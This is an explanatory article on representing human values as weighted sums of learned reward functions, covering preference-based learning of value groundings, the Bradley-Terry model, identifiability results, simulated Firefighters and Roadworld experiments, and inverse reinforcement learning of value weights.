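# Representing Human Values as Weighted Sums of Learned Reward Functions

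## What does it mean to represent values as a weighted sum?

A weighted-sum model of human values describes what a person cares about in a mathematical form that a machine can compute with. It has two layers. The lower layer is a set of scoring functions, one for each value that matters in the setting, such as safety, comfort, or fairness. Each function measures how far an option promotes its value. The upper layer is a list of weights, numbers that represent how much each value matters to the person. To rate an option, the model multiplies each score by the weight of its value and adds up the products. It predicts that the person prefers the option with the higher total.

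Computer scientists build such models for software that acts on someone's behalf, such as a route planner or a program that negotiates for its user. Two users may agree about what makes a journey safe and still want different journeys. Because the model separates the scores from the weights, a designer can keep the scores and change only the weights. Both are hard to write by hand, so recent work tries to learn them from people's comparisons between options and from their behavior.

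The most developed version comes from a group around Andrés Holgado-Sánchez, Holger Billhardt and Sascha Ossowski at Universidad Rey Juan Carlos in Madrid. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) covers single choices and tests the model on data about train journeys. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) covers behaviour that unfolds step by step. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) covers step-by-step behaviour in groups of people with different priorities.

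### Options, behaviour and rewards

In the simplest case, the model scores options, such as routes to a destination or the outcomes of different government policies. Many decisions come in sequence, though, and for these the model uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn to collect as much reward as possible.

A *state* describes the agent's situation at one moment, and an *action* is something the agent can do there. In the road network that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use as their running example, the state is the stretch of road a car is on, and the action is the choice of the next stretch. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state after an action. In the road network this probability is either one or zero, because the same turn always leads into the same street. In other settings the outcome is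 uncertain, and the group uses this uncertainty to model norms. An action that breaks a rule leads to one state if somebody detects and punishes the violation, and to another if nobody does.

A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as one complete car journey. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action an agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. A *reward function* describes what the agent wants by assigning a number to each state and action, and the modeller treats the agent as trying to maximize the total. States, actions, transition probabilities and a reward function together make up a *Markov decision process*, where "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action.

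Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a high total reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from observed behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it.

### From a word to a ranking

A *value label* is only a name, so a route planner could not work out from the word "safety" alone whether a motorway is better than a country road. The Madrid group adopts Osman and D'Inverno's general definition of values as abstract concepts that guide behaviour. This is broad enough to cover both the lists that psychologists have drawn up and the values specific to one trade or setting. In *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, Morgan and Wyner found that the consensus among definitions in 57 articles on software that reasons with values had nearly the same wording, although authors in that literature often use the word without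 defining it.

A label acquires a meaning in a particular setting through an *alignment function*, which gives each option a number: the higher the number, the more the option promotes the value. Write Aᵢ(e) for the score of option e on value number i. The scores rank the options on that value, so that e′ is at least as safe as e exactly when its safety score is at least as high:

e ≼ᵢ e′ if and only if Aᵢ(e) ≤ Aᵢ(e′)

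Mathematicians call a ranking of this kind a weak order. It covers every pair of options and allows ties. The alignment functions for all m values together form the *grounding*:

G(e) = (A₁(e), A₂(e), …, Aₘ(e))

The grounding turns each option into a list of m numbers. Such lists often leave open which of two options somebody will prefer, since one may score higher on safety and the other on comfort. To settle that, one needs the agent's *value system*, its ranking of the options by all its values together. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define this very generally at first. Any function of the m scores will do, provided that it puts the options in the order in which the agent puts them. They then narrow the choice to weighted sums, and the reason that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gave in 2025 was to keep the functions simple and interpretable. The agent's overall score for an option is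 then

U(e) = w₁A₁(e) + w₂A₂(e) + … + wₘAₘ(e)

where the *value weights* w₁ to wₘ are non-negative and by convention sum to 1. The convention costs nothing. If every weight doubles, every total doubles too, and each comparison between options comes out as before, so the weights (2, 1) and (2/3, 1/3) describe the same value system. A learner therefore has no need to recover the very function in the agent's head, if there is one. Any function that ranks the options in the same order will serve. The ban on negative weights does restrict the model: an agent may be indifferent to a value, with a weight of zero, but no agent can want a value to fare badly.

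### Two routes to one destination

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a driver choosing between a short route through a city centre, where congestion wastes fuel, and a slightly slower one by highway. The two values are efficiency, which measures the time the trip takes, and sustainability, which measures the fuel the car burns. Both are written as negative numbers, so scores nearer to zero are better. The driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability.

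| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | 2 × (−1.8) + 1 × (−2.0) = −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | 2 × (−2.1) + 1 × (−1.2) = −5.4 |

The driver takes the highway, even though efficiency has the larger weight and the city route is more efficient. The highway scores 0.3 lower on efficiency, which counts double and so lowers its total by 0.6, but it scores 0.8 higher on sustainability. The driver would take the city route only if efficiency weighed more than 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7, times as much as sustainability. With weights of (3, 1), for instance, the totals are −7.4 for the city and −7.5 for the highway, so the driver takes the city route.

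Under some earlier models of value-based choice, the driver would go through the city however much fuel that used. These models apply values strictly in order of importance, so a lesser value can matter only when the greater ones tie. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on a lesser value compensates for a loss on a greater one. Many everyday trade-offs look like this, but some of people's priorities do not, and a weighted sum cannot express all of them. The meaning of "twice as important" also depends on the units. If the modeller measures fuel on another scale, the weights must change to describe the same driver.

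### Scores that add up along the way

When the options are whole trajectories, there are usually too many to score one at a time. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues make three assumptions that reduce the problem to single steps.

They assume, to begin with, that a trajectory's score on a value is a sum of rewards over its steps. Each value has its own reward function Rᵢ, and for a trajectory τ that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ with actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ,

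Aᵢ(τ) = Rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + Rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + … + Rᵢ(sₙ, aₙ)

In the road network, each stretch of road has an average travel time and an average fuel consumption, and the journey's two scores are the sums of these along the route. A modeller who wants early steps to count for more can shrink later rewards with a discount factor below 1, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note in their paper with Vamplew.

The second assumption is that an agent's overall preference between trajectories follows a weighted sum of their value scores, with non-negative weights. The paper acknowledges that this is strict and limits the value systems an agent can have. The third assumption is that agents choose by value scores first and use other considerations only to break ties. A driver who takes a lower-scoring coastal route for the view violates this assumption if the model's only values are efficiency and sustainability.

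The authors hypothesize that an artificial agent that weighs values in this way can reproduce the outcomes of human deliberation precisely enough, and they leave testing this in real-world settings to later work. They do not offer the model as an account of human psychology, which would be a stretch. They cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that quick intuitions drive most moral judgement and that conscious weighing plays a smaller part. The model is consequentialist. It treats values as different sources of good and rates a course of action by how much of each it yields, with no separate place for duties or virtues.

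The second assumption has a mathematical payoff. Write out the overall score of a trajectory and put the first assumption into it:

U(τ) = Σᵢ wᵢAᵢ(τ) = Σᵢ wᵢ Σₜ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) = Σₜ Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)

The last step only changes the order of addition, which is always allowed in a finite sum. The inner sum now concerns a single step, so one can treat it as the agent's own reward function,

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₘRₘ(s, a)

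and the overall score of a trajectory is simply the total of R along it.

Suppose the city route has two stretches of road, with efficiency rewards of −1.5 and −0.3 and sustainability rewards of −0.4 and −1.6. These invented figures add up to the example's −1.8 and −2.0. With weights (2, 1), the first stretch scores −3.4 and the second −2.2, which gives the same total as before, −5.6. Another driver might judge a journey by whichever value it serves worst, which for the whole journey is sustainability, at −2.0. The worst scores for the two stretches are −1.5 and −1.6, which sum to −3.1. The step-by-step calculation therefore gives this driver the wrong answer, and anyone planning a route would have to keep track of both running totals until the journey ended.

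A weighted sum removes the bookkeeping by turning a problem with m values into an ordinary Markov decision process with one reward function for each agent. Every standard method then applies, including those that compute the best policy for a given reward and inverse methods that infer a reward from behaviour. This convenience is a large part of why the linear form is so common in work on multiple objectives, but it has no bearing on whether people's preferences really are linear.

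### Naming, grounding and weighing

Using the model requires deciding which values to include, what each means in the setting, and how much each counts for a given person. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues study the meanings and weights, and assume that *value identification* has already supplied the names of the values. Researchers identify values through surveys, conversations with the people affected, or programs that classify the values expressed in texts. They can also use ready-made lists from psychology. The best known is Shalom Schwartz's list of ten types of value, which includes security, achievement, benevolence and tradition.

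Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use the term value grounding learning for the task of inferring an alignment function for each value, given the labels. The evidence consists of judgements about one value at a time, such as which of two journeys is more sustainable and by how much. Value system identification then takes the alignment functions as fixed and estimates an agent's weights from the agent's choices. Experts may supply the comparisons, but the choices have to come from the person whose weights one wants to know. Estimating the weights does not depend on how the alignment functions were obtained, so a researcher could obtain the functions from a questionnaire and still infer the weights from behaviour.

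In this model, all agents share one grounding. They may disagree about how much fairness matters, but they largely agree about which options are fair. This assumption makes weights comparable. If one driver has a weight of 0.7 on safety and another has 0.3, their priorities differ only if both weights apply to the same safety score. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement can fail, since fairness may mean balanced give and take to one person and an equal division of the workload to another. They expect agreement within particular domains, such as medicine, where autonomy and beneficence have fairly settled meanings. Their 2025 paper supports the assumption with the sociological idea of socialisation, by which a society passes its values on to new members. They expect weights to vary between people, and the paper with Vamplew cites the World Values Survey, in which people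 from different countries hold diverging opinions on matters of value. Groundings may not be so much more uniform than weights, and the data on real people bear on this question.

### Where the idea comes from

Inverse reinforcement learning used weighted sums well before anyone in the field named the terms after values. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. For a finite set of states, they could list a reward for each state. For very large or infinite sets, they approximated the reward with a linear function, that is, a weighted sum. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that they built this function from feature functions that describe each state in numbers.

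Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the linear form at the centre. Their example was highway driving, in which a driver trades off a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight liking for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng remarked that they could drive competently and still did not believe they could write down the weights. They therefore assumed that an expert driver tries to maximise

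R(s) = w · φ(s)

where φ(s) is a list of known features of the state, such as whether the car has just hit another, and the dot means that one multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. From linearity they derived that the expected total reward of a policy equals w · μ(π), where μ(π) lists the total amount of each feature that the policy π can expect to collect, with later amounts discounted. If a learner finds a policy with the same feature totals as the expert's, it earns the same reward as the expert under any weights whatever. So the learner can drive as well as the expert without ever discovering what the expert's weights are.

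This suited Abbeel and Ng, because they wanted a policy. It doesn't help someone who wants to know a person's values, since the weights are what they are trying to find. Abbeel and Ng's model also differs from the Madrid group's in what the weights multiply. In Abbeel and Ng's, a designer supplies the features, and the weights may be negative, as one would want for a collision. In the Madrid group's, the weights multiply reward functions that the system has learned from people's judgements about named values.

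The wider problem got its name from worries about much more powerful machines. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* argued that a superintelligent machine would act as its makers programmed it, that their formal specification might not match their intentions well, and that researchers should look for ways to build a system that learns what to value. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute released the report in January 2015 as the last of six that set out its research agenda (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that nobody has yet addressed Soares's problem as a whole, and they claim to treat only part of it.

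Liscio and colleagues divided a related problem, called value inference, into three steps: identifying the values relevant to a decision, estimating each person's value system, and aggregating those systems into one for the whole group. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues observe that none of these steps produces a measure of how well a given decision accords with a given value. Their grounding is meant to provide that measure.

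The remaining strand is research on *value-aware* agents, programs that represent human values explicitly and can reason about them. Montes, Osman and Sierra are among its main proponents. Montes and colleagues scored a norm by the outcomes it would permit, using a function that gives each value a meaning in the domain and is close to an alignment function. Osman and D'Inverno arranged values in taxonomies, from general concepts down to properties that can be checked in a context. Sierra had earlier helped shape Agreement Technologies, the study of software agents that reach agreements on behalf of people, and the Madrid group places its work in that field. An older tradition represents values in logic and in formal models of argument, and uses them to justify an action or a legal decision. Morgan and Wyner contrast such hand-built, traceable systems with systems whose behaviour comes from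 data and whose reasoning stays implicit. A weighted sum of learned reward functions combines explicit values, as in the hand-built systems, with numbers that come from data.

### Learning a reward with no named values in it

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) also addresses how machines can pursue what people want, but it does not separate one value from another. It describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the possible settings of θ and updates it as the human acts. Because the human gains when the robot's estimate improves, the human may do better by teaching the robot, even if that means taking a less rewarding action now.

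In one of their examples the two make office supplies, and the reward for p paperclips and q staples is

θp + (1 − θ)q

with θ between 0 and 1. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If it knew that θ was 0.5, it would do best to make 50 of each, for a reward of 50 against 45, while for any θ above 5/9 it should make only paperclips. This is a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1, so linearity does not distinguish the two approaches. What differs is the thing that carries the weight. Paperclips and staples are goods that the robot can count, and nothing in θ corresponds to thrift or comfort or any other value that might explain why the human prefers one to the other. In the general definition θ may be any parameter of any reward function. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues make this their objection: the robot may come to behave as the human wishes, yet no representation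 of what a particular value means comes out of the process.

The cooperative game is the more realistic model on another point, because it allows for deliberate teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as an expert would alone is not always the best way to teach the robot, and they expect users to depart from expert behaviour to convey more. The Madrid group's third assumption rules this out. If a driver makes a detour to show the system an unfamiliar road, the model can only count the detour as evidence of the driver's priorities.

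Named values are most useful when a system serves many people. Once the system has learned from comparisons what counts as safe on a road network, it can use the same alignment function for every driver who shares that understanding of safety. For each new driver, it has to estimate only one number per value, and the driver can read and dispute those numbers.

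## How is the meaning of each value learned from comparisons?

An alignment function for safety has to be learned from evidence about safety alone. A researcher could apply inverse reinforcement learning to drivers who were trying only to be safe. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use comparisons instead, because a person's best behaviour reveals little about the options they passed over.

In their example, an agent has three actions, a, b and c, and always chooses a for the sake of one value. Any reward function that scores a above the other two explains this behaviour. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for a, b and c would work, and so would 3, 1 and 2, although these rank b and c in opposite orders.

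The disagreement matters once the agent has a second value to consider. Suppose those rewards are for safety, the comfort rewards for a, b and c are 0, 5 and 5, and the agent gives both values equal weight. If the safety rewards are 3, 2 and 1, the totals are 3, 7 and 6, so the agent should choose b. If they are 3, 1 and 2, the totals are 3, 6 and 7, so it should choose c. In their paper with Vamplew, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also warn that rewards learned from behaviour may distinguish only the best conduct from the rest.

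Asking somebody whether b or c is safer settles the question directly. Learning from such answers is called preference-based reinforcement learning. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues published a method of this kind for training a policy that people would approve of. The Madrid group adapts that method but wants the reward function itself, since it will serve as the meaning of the value.

### From scores to predicted judgements

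Each entry in the data contains two trajectories, τ and τ′, and a label y. In the simplest version, y is 1 if the judge thinks τ promotes the value more, 0 if the judge thinks τ′ does, and 0.5 if they seem equal. In the group's 2025 paper, which compares single options in this way, each judge can label a different subset of the pairs.

To check a candidate alignment function against these labels, the learner must turn two scores into a number between 0 and 1. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

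p(τ over τ′) = exp A(τ) / (exp A(τ) + exp A(τ′))

Here exp is the exponential function and A is the alignment function for the value in question. Dividing the top and bottom by exp A(τ) gives an equivalent form,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = A(τ) − A(τ′)

so the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. In the example of the two routes, the city route leads the highway by 0.3 on efficiency, which gives p ≈ 0.57. On sustainability it trails by 0.8, which gives p ≈ 0.31. Equal scores give exactly 0.5, and a very large lead gives a number close to 1. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing.

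### The loss and the training loop

The learner measures its error with the *cross-entropy loss*. For N comparisons,

L = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss is lowest when every prediction p equals its label y. Confident mistakes increase it a lot. For example, if the label is 1, a prediction of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a prediction of 0.1 adds 2.3.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues represent each value's reward function by a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes in features of a state and an action, such as the length and type of a road, and puts out a reward. Training then runs as follows:

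1. Set the parameters to some starting values.
2. Draw a batch of comparisons from the data for this value.
3. For each comparison, add up the network's rewards along each trajectory, and put the two totals into the Bradley-Terry formula to get p.
4. Adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on the batch.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

The whole procedure is repeated for the next value, with that value's own comparisons.

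The adjustment in step 4 has a simple form. For a single comparison, the slope of the loss with respect to the lead d is p − y. If the label is 0.57 and the network currently predicts 0.50, the slope is −0.07, and the update raises the first trajectory's total relative to the second's. The closer the prediction gets to the label, the smaller the correction. (The accepted manuscript prints this update without the minus sign that belongs to the loss. Anyone who copied the line literally would push the parameters the wrong way.)

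A judge rates a journey as a whole and does not say which stretch made it safe. The learner has to infer this from the features that different journeys share. If journeys through residential streets are repeatedly judged less efficient, the efficiency reward for residential streets falls. But if two kinds of road always appear together and in the same proportion, the learner cannot separate their effects.

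### Why order alone is not enough

Labels of 0, 0.5 and 1 can teach the learner how to rank trajectories on each value. A weighted sum also depends on the sizes of the gaps. Take the two routes again and multiply every sustainability score by a tenth. The city route goes from −2.0 to −0.2 and the highway from −1.2 to −0.12, so the highway is still the more sustainable of the two. With the same weights, (2, 1), the totals become

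- city: 2 × (−1.8) + 1 × (−0.2) = −3.8
- highway: 2 × (−2.1) + 1 × (−0.12) = −4.32

The driver who took the highway before now takes the city route, although neither value-by-value ranking has changed.

In this case, changing the weights to (2, 10) would return the totals to −5.6 and −5.4. Stretching or shrinking the whole scale of one value therefore does no lasting harm to predictions, as long as the weights are estimated afterwards on the new scale.

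Other distortions are beyond repair. In the supplement to their 2025 paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues work through a case with three options and two values. On the first value, the agent ranks e₁ above e₃ and e₃ above e₂. On the second value, the order is reversed. Overall, the agent prefers e₁ to e₂ and e₂ to e₃. Two candidate groundings, G₁ and G₂, differ only in how e₃ scores on the second value:

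| Option | Scores under G₁ | Total under G₁ with weights (0.6, 0.4) | Scores under G₂ | Total under G₂ with weights (w₁, w₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | (1, 0) | 0.6 | (1, 0) | w₁ |
| e₂ | (0, 1) | 0.4 | (0, 1) | w₂ |
| e₃ | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.3w₁ + 0.7w₂ |

Both groundings reproduce every value-by-value comparison, so both score 1, the maximum, on *coherence*, the group's measure of agreement with such comparisons. Under G₁, the weights (0.6, 0.4) also put the options in the order the agent prefers, as does any w₁ between 0.5 and 0.7 if the weights sum to 1.

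Under G₂, no weights can rank e₁ above e₂ and e₂ above e₃. Ranking e₁ above e₂ requires w₁ > w₂. Ranking e₂ above e₃ requires w₂ > 0.3w₁ + 0.7w₂, which simplifies to w₂ > w₁ and contradicts the first requirement. G₂ places e₃ on the line between e₁ and e₂, so e₃'s total always lies between theirs, and e₃ can never come last on its own.

A learner given only rankings cannot distinguish G₁ from G₂. If it picks G₂, it will fail at the next stage, even though a linear model of this agent exists. The 2025 paper learns the grounding and the weights together, so that people's overall choices help select a grounding for which suitable weights exist.

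### Asking by how much

The 2026 journal paper by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues asks more of the judges instead. The label y may now be any number between 0 and 1, and it states how much more one trajectory promotes the value than the other. The scale comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the true alignment scores:

y = exp A(τ) / (exp A(τ) + exp A(τ′))

The formula normally gives the probability that someone will prefer τ. Here the authors use it as a fixed scale for the size of a difference, with no chance involved. A label of 0.57 means τ is ahead by about 0.3, and a label of 0.73 means it is ahead by 1.

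One such judgement is enough to separate the two groundings in the counterexample. On the second value, e₂ leads e₃ by 0.7 under G₁, which gives a label of 0.67, but by only 0.3 under G₂, which would give 0.57.

Ordinary yes-or-no comparisons can carry the same information if people's inconsistency follows a known pattern. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that comparisons with Boltzmann noise, the randomness described by the Bradley-Terry formula, are less ambiguous than comparisons without noise. If somebody picks the city route as the more efficient in 57 of 100 trials, we can infer that it leads by about 0.3, but if they pick it every time, we can infer only that it leads. This source of information is fragile because it needs many judgements of similar pairs and depends on people's errors following that formula.

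Without noise, minimizing the loss pushes the scores apart. If the label is always 1, a lead of 1 gives a loss of 0.31 and a lead of 3 gives 0.05, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. The final gap depends on the design of the network and on when training stops, neither of which is related to safety.

### What exact labels guarantee

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove three propositions about learning from quantified comparisons. Proposition 1 says that for every trajectory in the data, the learned total equals the true total plus a constant:

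R̂(τ) = R(τ) + C

The constant C is the same for every option. The proof starts from the minimum of the loss, where each prediction equals its label, so the learned difference in score within each pair equals the true difference. If the city route scores 0.3 higher than the highway, and the highway scores 0.7 higher than a coast road, these two comparisons fix all three scores relative to one another. Because the highway is in both pairs, the constant must be the same for both.

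The result requires such a chain of comparisons between every pair of trajectories in the data. If judges never compared a northern route with a southern one, the learner could shift all the southern scores up or down without changing the loss. The proposition also assumes that the network can represent the true reward function, that training finds the minimum of the loss, and that the labels follow the formula exactly.

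The last of these is a strong assumption about people. If a judge gives 0.57 for the city route over the highway and 0.67 for the highway over the coast road, the judge must give 0.73 for the city route over the coast road. A person might easily say 0.65 instead. In that case no alignment function fits all three labels, and the learner can only find a compromise. Even with perfect labels, the proposition does not cover trajectories outside the data.

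Proposition 2 covers the step from separate values to a weighted sum. Write **R**(τ) for the list of a trajectory's true totals, one per value, and **R̂**(τ) for the learned ones. Suppose that for all trajectories

**R**(τ) = b**R̂**(τ) + **K**

where b is a single positive number and **K** is a list of constants. Then the true and the learned grounding rank all trajectories identically under any given weights **w**. Multiplying both sides by the weights shows why:

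**w** · **R**(τ) = b(**w** · **R̂**(τ)) + **w** · **K**

The last term is the same for every trajectory and b is positive, so neither changes the order of the trajectories. Each value may have its own constant, but all values must share the scale factor b. Shrinking sustainability alone to a tenth changed the driver's choice because it breaks this condition. When the assumptions of Proposition 1 hold for every value, b equals 1 and the condition holds for the trajectories in the data.

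The shared scale is hard to interpret when the judges are human. A label of 0.73 on safety would have to mean the same amount of difference as 0.73 on comfort, and it is unclear what "the same amount" of safety and comfort would be. This is less serious for predicting choices, because weights estimated afterwards can adjust for a separate scale for each value. But it does harm if judges stretch a scale unevenly, for instance by exaggerating small differences and playing down large ones, which is the kind of distortion that turned G₁ into G₂.

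Proposition 3 concerns how many trajectories the learner needs when a value's reward is itself a weighted sum of p known features of each step. In the best case, comparisons among p + 1 trajectories recover the reward function exactly, so even the constant C disappears. This holds for all trajectories, including those that nobody judged.

Suppose that efficiency depends on distance and the number of traffic lights, each with an unknown weight. The learner can find both weights by comparing three journeys whose distances and lights are (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). If the first journey is preferred to the second with a label of 0.67, each extra unit of distance lowers the efficiency score by about 0.7. If the first is preferred to the third with a label of 0.57, each extra light lowers the score by about 0.3. The learner can then use these weights to score any journey.

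But the three journeys have to be well chosen. With (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), distance and lights always rise together, so the comparisons show only their combined effect on the reward. The formal condition rules this out by requiring that, in a table where each row lists one trajectory's feature totals followed by a 1, no row is a linear combination of the others. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that in practice people seldom know whether a reward is linear or which trajectories to choose, so real datasets should be much larger than p + 1.

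### Can people supply the numbers?

People are not used to stating differences on a Bradley-Terry scale, and large differences get nearly identical labels. A lead of 5 corresponds to a label of 0.993 and a lead of 6 to 0.998, which few judges could tell apart. Long trajectories can easily differ by such amounts because their scores are sums over many steps. A designer could use a larger unit for all the values, which Proposition 2 permits, but then the labels for small differences would all be close to 0.5.

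For cases where precise judgements are not available, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest ratings. A judge rates each trajectory from 1 to X on the value, and the learner puts the ratings into the formula in place of the true scores:

y ≈ exp rate(τ) / (exp rate(τ) + exp rate(τ′))

A one-point lead in the ratings becomes a label of 0.73, a two-point lead becomes 0.88, and a four-point lead becomes 0.98. Giving ratings is far easier for the judge, and according to the paper, ratings have proved useful in other reinforcement learning tasks. They also improve on a simple ranking because the judge can show that one route is slightly safer than another and much safer than a third.

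Still, the formula treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and judges may not use the scale that way. Rounding can also erase the trade-off that the weights are supposed to describe. In the driver's example, an expert might give both routes 3 out of 5 for efficiency, because they take nearly the same time, and give the city route 2 and the highway 3 for sustainability. Any driver who cares at all about sustainability should then choose the highway, but with the original scores a driver with weights (3, 1) chooses the city. A longer scale or an average over many experts would reduce this error.

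*Representing Human Values as Weighted Sums of Learned Reward Functions* also suggests combining several people's yes-or-no judgements or ratings into a consensus label. With yes-or-no judgements, the label may measure agreement more than the size of the difference. If one road is very slightly safer than another and everybody can see it, all the judges will choose it and the label will be 1, just as if it were much safer.

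The journal paper does not test any of these substitutes. It acknowledges that dependence on human experts limits preference-based learning in practice, and lists a less demanding version as future work.

### Firefighters and Roadworld

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method in two simulated environments where the reward functions were already known. This let them generate comparisons of exactly the kind the propositions assume and check what the networks learned against the true reward functions.

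In *Firefighters*, an agent deals with a fire in a high-rise building. Five features describe the state: the intensity of the fire, the number of people inside, whether the equipment is ready, how well the firefighter knows the situation, and the firefighter's own health. They combine into 400 possible states, and in each the agent has five actions. The two values are *professionalism*, which means following good firefighting practice, and *proximity*, which means saving as many lives as possible even under hard conditions. Each action earns a reward between −1 and 1 on each value:

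| Action | Condition | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate occupants | People are inside | At most 1, and lower the fiercer the fire | 1.0 |
| Contain fire | Fire is burning | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Suppress fire aggressively | Fire is burning, equipment not ready | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Suppress fire aggressively | Fire is burning, equipment ready | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prepare equipment | Equipment not ready | 0.5 | −0.1 |
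| Update knowledge | Knowledge is poor | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Pointless actions, such as evacuating an empty building or preparing equipment that is already prepared, score −1 on both values. Any action that leaves the firefighter incapacitated also scores −1 on both.

*Roadworld* is a route-choice problem on part of the Shanghai road network, with 714 road segments as its states. The values are sustainability, comfort and efficiency, and their rewards are the negatives of fuel consumption, a discomfort cost and travel time. The authors calculated each cost by multiplying a segment's length by a fixed figure for its road type. The figures for fuel, discomfort and time are 12, 30 and 14.29 for a primary road, and 20, 1 and 66.67 for a residential street. Faster roads are therefore less comfortable. The authors then rescaled the three costs to similar ranges.

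For each value, the researchers generated trajectories of up to 50 steps with a policy that took a random action 80 per cent of the time and otherwise the action that best served the value. This gave the learner plenty of mediocre and bad behaviour to compare that recordings of experts would have lacked. They used 10,000 comparisons drawn from 9,000 trajectories for Firefighters, and 7,000 drawn from 2,500 for Roadworld. They made sure that chains of comparisons linked the trajectories, as Proposition 1 requires. They trained for 200 iterations and repeated everything ten times.

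The main test checked whether the learned grounding preserved preferences once the values were combined. It applied the same weights to the true and the learned scores for 1,000 random pairs of trajectories, then counted how often both gave the same verdict (first better, second better, or indifferent). Totals within 0.04 of each other counted as indifferent, which affected fewer than 7 per cent of the pairs.

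| Environment | Comparisons | Sets of weights tested | Preferences preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | 10,000 | 6 | 98.7% to 99.5% |
| Roadworld | 7,000 | 10 | 100% for every set |

In Firefighters, the weights that most favored proximity gave the lowest figures, though the differences were no larger than the spread between repetitions. The Roadworld network recovered the rewards for individual states and actions almost perfectly, and the Firefighters network came reasonably close. In both environments, these groundings were good enough for the next stage, estimating an agent's weights.

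Roadworld was easier because its rewards are linear in the features. It was easier still because the network's three inputs, the negatives of fuel, discomfort and time, were the value rewards themselves, so training only had to match each input to its value. By Proposition 3, four well-chosen journeys could have been enough.

In Firefighters, the reward depends on combinations of conditions. Preparing equipment is worth 0.5 on professionalism when the equipment is not ready and −1 when it is, so adding a fixed reward for the action to a fixed reward for the state of the equipment could not reproduce the whole table. The network needed three hidden layers, of 50, 100 and 50 units, to learn these rules. Its design helped somewhat with scale by restricting its outputs to between −1 and 1, the range of the true rewards. Designers working with human judges would not know that range in advance.

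## How are an agent's weights inferred from its behaviour?

Once the grounding is in place, an agent's value system is just one weight per value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues estimate these weights from trajectories that the agent chose for itself. Behaviour was a poor source for learning what safety means, but the weights leave much less to infer. If every stretch of road already has a safety score and a comfort score, we only need to infer from a driver's routes how much comfort the driver gives up for a given gain in safety. They also conjecture that such trajectories are relatively easy to obtain in the real world.

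Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons why an agent's weights cannot be inferred just by searching for weights under which its behaviour is optimal. First, weights of zero make all behaviour equally good, so any behaviour is optimal under them. Second, real behaviour is imperfect. If a driver takes the highway on seven mornings out of ten and the city centre on the other three, this is optimal only under weights that rate the two routes exactly equal, and such weights cannot explain why the driver takes the highway more often.

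### Probabilities in place of a best route

Abbeel and Ng had worked around the problem by matching the expert's feature totals. Their algorithm builds a collection of policies. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy in the collection by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights give the expert more than a tiny margin. Choosing among the collected policies at random, with suitable probabilities, then yields nearly the expert's totals. But many different mixtures yield those totals, and Ziebart and colleagues object that the method offers no way to choose between them.

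They choose the probability distribution over trajectories that matches the totals and has the highest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Any other choice would favour some trajectories for reasons that the totals do not support. When actions have certain outcomes, the distribution has a simple form. In the notation for value systems, with **A**(τ) for the list of a trajectory's scores on each value,

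P(τ) = exp(**w** · **A**(τ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(**w** · **A**) over all the trajectories the agent could have taken. Trajectories with equal totals are equally probable, and each extra point multiplies a trajectory's probability by e, or about 2.7. With only two routes to choose from, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again.

Doubling every weight now makes the agent more likely to take the best route, though it doesn't change how the routes rank. The overall size of the weights therefore describes how consistently the agent acts on its priorities, which are given by the ratio between the weights.

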